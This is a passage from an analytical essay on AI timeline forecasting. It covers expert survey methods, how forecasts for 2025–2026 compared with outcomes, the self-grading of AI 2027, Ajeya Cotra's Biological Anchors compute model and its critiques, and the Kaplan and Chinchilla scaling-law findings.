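The individual dates are less reliable than the change between surveys, because they depend heavily on how AI Impacts asked. It asked half the respondents in which year the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half how likely the result was within a given number of years. In 2023, the 50% date was 17 years ahead with the first wording and 34 years ahead with the second. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. But Grace and colleagues used both wordings in both rounds, and a bias that stays the same between surveys distorts the change much less than the dates. Even the later of the two 2023 answers was earlier than the combined forecast of 2022.

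To turn thousands of answers into one date, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. In the 2016 survey, for example, the plain median answer to the first wording was 2057, four years before the published date of 2061.

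The forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the combined forecast was 30 years for respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Only 10% of those invited to the 2024 round replied, and Portfolio reports that this round probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less at conferences than they used to. Those staff know more about unreleased systems but have a financial interest in AI.

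### What respondents thought progress depended on

In 2016 AI Impacts also asked survey respondents to estimate how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if one input, such as computing power or data, had been in shorter supply. Each person considered three of five inputs, chosen at random, so between 59 and 71 people answered about each input.

| Imagined change over the past decade | Median loss of progress |
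|---|---|
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Half as much effort on the size and availability of training data | 40% |
| Half as much funding | 40% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% |

These researchers already considered data a significant input in 2016, when few people were worried about running out of text. The wording may explain why they rated hardware slightly higher, since respondents were comparing a large cut in hardware with what was probably a smaller cut in data. If hardware costs fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold, hardware would be four times as expensive at the end of the decade. Half the effort on data might leave datasets half as large, or only somewhat worse.

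If each input had contributed separately to progress, halving all five would have halved progress, so the losses from halving each one alone would add up to about 50%. The median losses add up to 210%, or 170% excluding funding, which pays for the other four. Respondents seem to have thought that the inputs work only together.

AI Impacts asked about having less of each input instead of more, so the answers cannot show which input was limiting progress. A bakery with exactly enough flour for its oven would lose half its output if it lost half its flour or half its oven capacity, but it would gain nothing from doubling only one of them.

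Grace and colleagues repeated the question in 2023. Respondents again thought that slower falls in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most. They now thought that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have reduced it the least, with data and funding in between. Algorithms had ranked joint first seven years earlier, and developers had greatly increased the size of their models since then. The differences were small, and Grace and colleagues thought the fairly even spread counted against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. They also suspected that some people had misunderstood the question, because so many answered that the change would have prevented none of the progress or all of it.

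### Forecasts of 2025 and 2026 against results

Nobody can yet score a forecast of human-level AI for 2042, but short-range forecasts can be checked within a year or two. At the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
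|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on an ordinary computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

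The forecasters predicted the test scores well, with one forecast too high, two almost exact and two too low, but they underestimated revenue by about half. AI Digest had recruited this unusual group mainly through social media and its own newsletter. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less, and half the group expected machines that could do every task by 2030.

Other groups expected much slower progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Todd, a writer on AI, joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

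Experts also underestimated AI's progress in programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to Todd, AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

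Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but Todd thinks their predictions would have been fairly accurate if what they promised in six months had been expected in six to eighteen. However, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

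In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of June 2026, the public's median forecast for December came true before the survey closed. Panelists were predicting AI's "time horizon", a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task, in hours of work by a human expert, that a model completes 80% of the time. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts for December were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. AI reached three hours in April, according to Todd, and METR updated its results on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

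The largest error was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, according to Todd. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

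Researchers were also wrong about the order in which AI would acquire skills. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in 27, but the mathematics came first. Developers can generate graded practice for mathematics, as they did for Go, because a program can check many of the answers. Nobody has a comparable supply of graded attempts at wiring houses. We would expect this order if the availability of suitable training data strongly affects which skills AI acquires, although wiring a house also poses mechanical difficulties that mathematics does not.

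Todd gives two reasons for underestimating AI progress. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd had not fully understood how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees a gain of two points and expects another two will forecast far too low.

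The first reason also limits what the scoring shows. Forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue all depended on whether the faster trend would continue, so anyone who got that wrong would miss on all of them. Like predictions from one mailing list, these errors are not independent, so a dozen of them are closer to one error than to twelve.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

At least one prominent forecast predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems that fully automate programming and then advance to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario the following February in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They compared the pace of progress on each measure with the scenario and found that, overall, progress was about 65% as fast. In July they raised this preliminary figure to about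 75%.

The scenario's final stage falls in 2027, 21 to 33 months after April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this becomes 32 to 51 months, which moves the final stage to between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it becomes 28 to 44 months, or between August 2027 and December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought even these later dates might be too early, because they expected growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow down. When they allowed for this, their model put the final stage between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

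The 65% figure is rough. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%. The time horizon for programming grew at 1.04 times the pace the forecasters' central model predicted, but at 0.66 times the pace of a curve they had published by mistake. The forecasters also graded themselves, though the low score suggests they weren't generous.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run in the year since OpenAI released GPT-4.5, although they were very uncertain because companies keep these figures secret. If they are right, most of AI's rapid improvement over that year came from something other than growth in the largest training runs, such as better methods or better data.

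Their own forecasts moved later and then earlier in the meantime. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, by another group of forecasters, reports that by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for an AI better than the best human programmers had moved back to late 2029, and Lifland's to early 2032. In April both dates moved about a year and a half earlier. One reason was that the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. If the target were twelve doublings away, that change alone would shorten the wait from 66 months to 48. By November 2026, Kokotajlo thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would happen "in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

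Mother Jones attributes much of the recent alarm to a METR report, for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, measured by well-specified tests, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic withheld the most important data as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot check how strong the evidence is.

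### Why test scores cannot date human-level AI

AI has repeatedly beaten forecasts, but this is only limited evidence that human-level AI will also come sooner than expected. People who expected slow progress on every front have been wrong on several, but forecasters with very different dates for human-level AI often agree about test scores. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted the scores about equally well, so those results can't show which group is right about the date.

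Forecasters with very different timelines for human-level AI can predict similar test scores because they interpret the scores differently. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Erdil can hold that view and still expect fast progress on tests if he thinks tests are a poor guide to the rest of human work. RE-Bench, for example, consists of seven tidy problems with quick feedback, while a real AI laboratory has millions of lines of code and many projects under way at once.

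In the June 2026 panel, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, but expected human-level AI only in 2047. The median expert expected them in 2030 and 2050. If AI manages the eight-hour tasks a year early, most of the roughly two-decade wait for human-level AI will remain unless AI improves just as quickly at everything else a professional does.

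Tests also favour skills for which training data are easy to produce. A test needs answers that someone can grade, preferably by computer, and developers can use the same kind of grading for reinforcement learning. Forecasters therefore get the most feedback on skills for which data are least likely to be scarce, and the least on work such as managing people or running a factory.

### When past errors are a guide

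Predictions from the 1950s to the 1970s were mostly too early, often by decades, while most of the forecasts that Todd scored were too slow. People use the early predictions to dismiss current forecasts, and Todd's results to argue for earlier dates. Each argument is strong only if the cause of the past error is still present.

The founders thought that the computers of their day were nearly powerful enough and that people could write down what a machine needed to know. Hardly anyone who forecast AI in 2025 believed either. Todd and the panelists were projecting trends in measured performance, and they mostly underestimated how fast performance would improve. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and the later forecasts were more accurate, so their record doesn't mean that today's forecasts are too slow.

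Forecasters may be repeating one of the founders' mistakes, which was to generalize from chess and logic to ordinary life. Those who now extrapolate from mathematics and programming to all intellectual work make a similar inference, though with far better evidence, since current systems also converse, translate and write. Whether this inference also fails depends largely on whether AI can learn the remaining skills without the plentiful, gradable examples that made mathematics and programming so tractable.

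## Forecasts based on the computing needed for training

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to run a program as capable as the human brain, but they gave much less thought to what it would take to find that program. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computing would be needed to find one by training a neural network. Her report, usually known as Biological Anchors, became an influential AI forecast. She gave a number for every step, so later researchers could check which were wrong.

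In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra told Filan (2021) that by transformative AI (TAI) she meant software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles in about two and a half years instead of 25. She thought a model could do this while being somewhat less capable overall than a person, so her target is slightly easier to reach than human-level AI.

### From the brain to a trained network

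Cotra started from a colleague's estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, ten times Moravec's final figure. The estimate is based on the brain having 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each firing about once a second, with each firing equivalent to one to ten arithmetic operations.

Cotra then raised the figure tenfold, to 10^16. A transformative model could be a little less capable than a brain, which was a reason to lower the figure, but engineers usually do worse than evolution. A camera, for example, is bulkier than an eye and takes far more energy to make. Cotra guessed that the networks of 2020 were about a hundred times less efficient than brains, and that the two adjustments combined to a factor of ten.

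The next step was to estimate the number of parameters, the values that a network learns. In a typical network, each parameter is used in 1 to 100 operations every time the network runs. To read, speak and react at human speed, the network would need to run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. Cotra settled on about 30 operations per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters. That is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3 had.

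Larger networks need more training examples. Cotra fitted a rule to existing models, and in her worked example it takes this form:

number of examples = 1,700 × (number of parameters)^0.8.

A network with ten times as many parameters needs 6.3 times as many examples. For 3 × 10^14 parameters, the rule gives about 6.5 × 10^14 examples, or roughly two per parameter.

The last quantity is the length of an example. Cotra called it the effective horizon length, and Epoch AI describes it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out almost at once. A model that runs a company might have to wait years. Training compute is then the product of three numbers:

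training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

With a horizon of one second, the estimate comes to 10^16 × 1 × 6.5 × 10^14, or about 6.5 × 10^30 operations. With a horizon of one year (32 million seconds), it comes to about 2 × 10^38.

Cotra applied the formula to a smaller problem, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a network somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 operations a second, and an hour of play per example. The formula gave about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost some $200 million in 2020. Developers have since used more than twenty times that much compute, and the best models can now work out the rules of unfamiliar environments in ARC-AGI-3. This fits her estimate, but it is a loose test because nobody trained those models by the method she had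 in mind.

### Why the horizon might be short or long

Horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She considered anything from one second to more than a year plausible. The computing needed for training varies by a factor of tens of millions across that range.

Her argument for a long horizon starts from the fact that people learn new skills from little practice. She thought a transformative model would need the same ability to take up unfamiliar jobs or do original research. She doubted that researchers could design such an efficient learner by hand, since the standard training algorithm had not become much more efficient in decades of use. Instead, they would have to train a network to be good at learning, which researchers call meta-learning. Evolution seems to have done this for animals, but each test of an animal's ability to learn took a generation, which lasted months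 or years.

There were also several reasons to expect a short horizon. People can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, as parents praise a child for doing homework. A model can imitate experts, or learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Skills learned on short problems may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat top players with a horizon of about two minutes, much shorter than a game, because its fast reactions made up for mediocre strategy.

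A small difference in how well skills carry over can greatly change the average horizon. In one of Cotra's calculations, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what is left goes to skills ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

### The six anchors

Cotra split the range of horizons into three cases and added three simpler comparisons with biology. She called these six hypotheses anchors and gave each a probability.

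| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median training compute | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32, with an upward adjustment | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, examples of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
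| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% is the probability that even 10^41 operations would not be enough. All these figures assume the methods of 2020. The medians come from wide probability distributions, so they do not exactly match the products of the central values above.

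For the evolution anchor, Cotra took about 10^16 seconds since the first nervous systems appeared. She assumed that the typical ancestor was as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm that performs perhaps 10,000 operations a second, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations a second = 10^41.

Cotra thought developers would need less computation than evolution used, since natural selection gets noisy feedback and its populations are larger than the search requires. The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes instead of all possible brains. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, so such a search would need far fewer examples. Cotra doubted that anyone could quickly design a network that compact.

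### How data enters the calculation

In Cotra's formula, training compute is proportional to the amount of data, so a model that needs twice as many examples, or examples twice as long, needs twice as much compute. A larger network needs more compute both because each second of experience takes more operations and because the network needs more experience. A network ten times the size therefore needs about 63 times the compute.

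The formula accounts for the time a model spends learning from its examples, but not the work of obtaining them. A brain-sized network with a one-second horizon would need 6.5 × 10^14 seconds of experience, or about 20 million years. At three tokens a second, the reading speed Cotra used for GPT-3, that is about 2,000 trillion tokens, at least several times more than leading models have learned from. With a one-year horizon, the network would need 650 trillion examples that each last a year. No workforce could supply them, so nearly all the experience would have to come from simulations running much faster than real time. Cotra imagined many copies of a model competing and cooperating in simulated worlds, much as our ancestors competed and cooperated.

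Cotra forecast when enough compute to train transformative AI would become affordable. She told Filan that transformative AI could come later than that if developers still lacked the data and environments. She thought the probabilities should be somewhat lower for this reason, but did not calculate how much lower.

Cotra also left out the computing needed to run the simulations. She argues that it is negligible for text, images and video, in a passage quoted at the start of *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. She writes that this is less clear for a rich simulated world, but that games and the programs that play them use similar amounts of computing, and she saw no reason for the games' share to grow. The post objects that the evolution anchor is different because the world in which animals evolved may be harder to simulate than their brains.

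A reader calculated in reply that adding 40% to the anchor would cover about 10^12 operations a second for every 10-metre by 10-metre square of the Earth's surface, roughly one good graphics card per square. Giving every worm its own graphics card would increase the computation needed about ten-million-fold. The objection matters most to people who use the evolution anchor as an upper limit on the date, and Cotra gave that anchor only a 10% probability.

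Other readers thought the omission of data was more serious. They argued that predicting the next word comes with an enormous natural supply of examples, but that nobody knew which examples would teach a model everything else. Defenders of the report replied that companies can buy data. A company that spent $10 billion on a training run could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years at $100,000 a year each. AI companies have since paid experts on a large scale, so the reply was partly right. But buying data works much better for tasks that take an expert an hour than for tasks that take a year.

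### A human lifetime and a training run

A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs 10^24 in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Training GPT-3 took about a third as many operations, and training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many. Grok 4, the largest training run known by mid-2026, took about 500 times as many. If developers had been able to match the efficiency of human learning, they would have had more than enough compute for human-level AI by 2023.

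Cotra did not expect AI models to learn with as little computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime. She raised the lifetime figure a thousandfold, to 10^27 floating-point operations, partly because existing models needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and partly because babies are born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She then raised it to 10^28, reasoning that if a smaller amount were enough, some company would already have trained a very profitable model.

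The comparison depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. With Bostrom's upper figure of 10^17 operations a second, a human lifetime comes to 10^26 operations, and Grok 4 used only five times that many. Even so, AI developers no longer lack the computing power to match a human lifetime, though the difference in data remains.

GPT-3 was trained on far more text than a person encounters by age 18, using about half as much computation as the person's brain. The brain performs about 6 × 10^23 operations in those 18 years, and Patel estimates that a person encounters about 200 million tokens in that time. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion, or 1,500 times as many. Its training used about 10^12 operations per token, compared with about 3 × 10^15 for the brain. Most of the brain's operations go into seeing, moving and everything else a body does, rather than language. Even so, people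 reach adult ability with far less text than GPT-3 was trained on and far more processing per token.

Cotra's figures for game-playing systems are evidence that machines learn less efficiently than people even when they learn from their own experience instead of from text. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 400,000 years of play to master the video game StarCraft II, and OpenAI's Dota 2 program needed 7,000, while professional players need a few years. AlphaStar, which learned largely by playing, was even less efficient than GPT-3, whose training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read.

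Experience alone therefore doesn't explain why people learn from so little. Much of the reason is probably a better learning method or a head start from evolution. A child's experience is also far more varied than a video game, but we can't tell from the comparison how much that helps. If evolution is the main reason, an estimate of the computation behind human learning should include some of evolution's as well as one lifetime's, which is why Cotra put most of her probability on the anchors between the two.

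### From a requirement to a date

Cotra turned the requirement into a date by forecasting prices, spending and methods. She assumed the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the economic output of the richest country. Better methods would halve the compute required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a maximum total reduction of between a hundredfold and a hundred-thousandfold.

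Cotra based her figures for methods mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. The study found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute, meaning the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because many researchers had worked directly on image recognition, whereas nobody could yet work directly on transformative AI. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input. When she released the report, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many inputs had not been estimated precisely.

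The forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors* (2022), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, each anchor taken alone gives a 50% chance by 2060, except the evolution anchor, which does not reach 50% until about 2090.

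Some critics thought Cotra forecast too much growth in the supply of compute. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* argues that the price of computing is unlikely to keep halving every two and a half years for half a century, and that using single values for important inputs made her final forecast look more certain than it was. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, superforecasters also differed substantially from Cotra on hardware prices, spending and methods. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run of 2024 was $35 million. GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million by early 2023, so Cotra's spending forecast was much closer than theirs.

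### Predicted and actual growth

In 2025 John Crox used data from Epoch AI to grade Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model. Davidson had added the effect of AI on AI research. As AI takes over research tasks, chips and methods improve faster, which leads to still better AI. This addition moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) reports predicted and actual growth in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, matching their forecast for effective compute.

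The largest error was in algorithmic progress. The forecast assumed that methods would become 30% more efficient each year, but efficiency roughly tripled each year, a gain of about 200%. Effective compute grew three times faster each year than forecast, and methods account for a factor of 2.3. The forecast also left out the growing length of training runs. Alexander attributes the underestimate of algorithmic progress to the choice of task. By 2019 researchers had found most of the easy savings in matching AlexNet, but the most advanced models still had a lot of room for improvement. Some of the apparent progress in algorithms may be due to better training data.

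The number of years until supply meets the requirement is the gap in orders of magnitude divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If the requirement is twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillion times, greater than the supply in 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year closes the gap in 12 ÷ 0.556, or 21.6 years, in 2041 or 2042. Growth of 10.7-fold a year closes it in 12 ÷ 1.029, or 11.7 years, in 2031 or 2032. Cotra's median was later than both dates because she expected growth to slow. Her settings for the years after 2025 imply growth of about 2.6-fold a year on the medium-horizon anchor, and at that rate closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes 29 years.

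Faster growth also means that errors in the estimated requirement shift the forecast date less. The long-horizon anchor is about 3,000 times the medium one. That difference delays the date by more than six years at 3.6-fold annual growth, but by less than three and a half years at 10.7-fold.

When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the median date moved to about 2030. An earlier run had shown how sensitive the model was to its inputs. According to a comment on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, optimistic settings with a median requirement of 10^31 operations gave full automation by late 2033 and a 28% chance of transformative AI before 2030. The post's preferred requirement was only ten times higher, but its estimate of that chance was 2%. That difference in the requirement adds only a year or two, so most of the disagreement must have come from other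 inputs.

### What the growth figures leave untested

Alexander considers the recalculated date a partial vindication because it agrees with what many forecasters now expect. Agreement with other forecasts is weaker evidence than agreement with an outcome. Epoch AI's data corrected the forecast's estimates of the computing supply, but the new date still depends on how much computing it would take to train human-level AI, which nobody has measured.

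If methods improved threefold a year for five years from 2020, matching the training of Grok 4, released in July 2025, would have taken about 1.2 × 10^29 operations with 2020 methods, about 240 times as many as were actually used. This is above the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 and about a hundredth of the short-horizon anchor's median. If effective compute, which accounts for better methods as well as more operations, kept growing 10.7-fold a year, the largest training run would reach the short-horizon anchor in mid-2027, the medium-horizon anchor in late 2030 and the long-horizon anchor in early 2034.

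Training has passed the middle of the lifetime range without producing transformative AI, as the economy has not begun to double every two and a half years. That counts a little against the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave a weight of only 5%. The anchors that require more computing power have not yet been tested. The dates also assume that training compute will keep growing at a rate the supply of chips may not support, since the total computing power of new chips has recently grown only 2.5-fold a year.

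Alexander argues that the evidence has already ruled out a horizon of seconds, because AI can do tasks that take people hours and is still not human-level. But METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's horizon length measures the experience in each training example. In pre-training that length is about a second, and reinforcement learning then adds longer tasks. If a model trained this way can do a day's work, skills learned over short periods do carry over to longer ones, which favours a shorter horizon in Cotra's sense and so a lower computing requirement.

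### Yudkowsky's objection

In a 2021 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky called forecasting AI by comparing it to biology a trick that never works. He objected to brain-based forecasts because machines need not use computing power as nature does, an objection that applies equally to forecasts based on evolution. He also expected new methods to make such calculations irrelevant. Similarly, calculating in 1900 how much engine power a bird-like machine needed would have told people little about when they would fly.

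According to Alexander's 2022 summary, Yudkowsky offered his own biological comparison, with some embarrassment. He thought Moravec had gone wrong by ignoring training, and that the computing needed for training lay somewhere between that of a human childhood and that of evolution. Those limits are 17 orders of magnitude apart, which is too wide a range to give much indication of a date. Yudkowsky nevertheless expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and had made a not entirely serious even-odds bet about 2030.

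Holden Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was better at setting limits than at picking a year. In an earlier summary on his blog, Cold Takes, he had pointed out that even some of the report's highest computing requirements would probably become affordable this century. If so, it was reasonable to take seriously the possibility of transformative AI this century. This is a fair defence of the report's broadest conclusion, provided that enough compute would be sufficient to produce such AI. It does not justify the date of 2052, and people who planned around that date would have expected too much time.

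Alexander thought that by 2026 events had supported both Cotra's method and Yudkowsky's expectation of an earlier date. AI had improved through larger training runs and steadily better methods, without the kind of revolution Yudkowsky had predicted. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come before the 2050s, because if existing methods were going to take that long, researchers would probably find something faster.

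Critics of this partial defence answered that something like a revolution had occurred. From 2024, developers got much better results by letting models reason at length before answering, and Cotra's formula has no term for gains of this kind. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Others replied that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person, so it gives a one-time boost and barely changes the long-term trend. Given the results of 2026, the boost looks larger than that reply implied, but it is unclear how much of it came from reasoning and how much from better training.

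The critics also attacked the averaging. Alexander had noted that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so using only the medium-horizon anchor hardly changes the forecast. This did not reassure the critics, who argued that if a method gives serious weight to counting the nerve signals of prehistoric worms, the middle of its range deserves suspicion too. An estimate that multiplies five quantities, each wrong by about a factor of two, will typically be wrong by a factor of four or five. Nobody had grounds to think Cotra's quantities were nearly that accurate, and she told Filan that her range for the computing requirement covered about 22 orders of magnitude.

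This is a strong criticism of the median date and a weaker one of the model as a whole. Because Cotra stated her assumptions separately, Crox could find the input that was most wrong and replace it, which nobody can do with an intuition, even one that turns out to be more accurate.

### A result that rests on one or two inputs

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model, though elaborate, depended mostly on the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, people will eventually be able to afford any amount of computing the model might require, even enough to simulate evolution. He added that the forecast of algorithmic progress was based on one paper about image recognition.

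Alexander rejects the first complaint, because every forecast has background conditions and Cotra's model is still useful once they hold. He accepts the more general point that the forecast depended on very few inputs. The one that Nostalgebraist had mentioned almost in passing turned out to be the most important. Formally testing how the date changes with each input might have revealed this in 2020. Cotra let readers change the inputs, but her own forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

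The formula's treatment of data can also move the forecast in the wrong direction. Cotra fixed the size of the network by comparison with the brain and then calculated how much data a network of that size needs. In practice, developers choose how to divide their compute between a larger network and more data. If researchers discovered that networks learn better when they are smaller and see more examples, developers could build a more capable model with the same compute, so AI should arrive sooner. But Cotra's formula would keep the network brain-sized and increase the number of examples, so training would require more compute and the forecast date would move later.

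## Experiments on how far computing power can stand in for data

Researchers trained hundreds of language models, varying the amount of text while keeping total compute the same, and found in 2022 that smaller models trained on more text do better. Cotra's formula handles this kind of finding badly. The history of AI can't provide the evidence that such experiments do, because data and computing power mostly grew together.

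### Larger models or more text

Most of these experiments measure a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token of a text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell smoothly as parameters, text or compute increased, but increasing only parameters or only text brought diminishing returns. The results implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text.

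Developers mostly followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and the largest model of its type in early 2022 had 530 billion, but neither was trained on more than 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer after training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. In one experiment, they fixed the compute at nine levels and tried a range of model sizes at each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones could not be trained on enough text with the same compute. The best model size and amount of text grew at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, both should be about 3.2 times as large. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

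By this rule, Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, was about four times too large for its compute. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with the same compute. They trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Gopher. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best model to score 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later.

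Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues set the size of training steps. Training adjusts a model's parameters in steps that shrink towards the planned end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues planned all their runs for the same number of tokens and used losses from partway through to represent shorter runs. The steps were still too large at that point, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Many of their models were also very small. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found that Hoffmann's advice still holds when the details of the analysis change.

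### Why forecasters began to count text

Training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Suppose a developer spent 5 × 10^26 operations, the estimate for Grok 4, on a single pass through new text. Kaplan's rule, scaled up from Gopher, gives about 2 trillion tokens for that run, while Hoffmann's gives about 40 trillion.

According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), the compute that developers use for pre-training grows fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by 3%. With compute growing that fast, the text a developer needs grows by about 45% a year under Kaplan's rule but doubles every year under Hoffmann's. Forecasters who trusted Hoffmann's rule therefore had to ask when text would run out, a question that those who trusted Kaplan's could ignore for many years. At Hoffmann's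 ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, Cotra's brain-sized network would need about 6,000 trillion tokens, three times as many as she had assumed.

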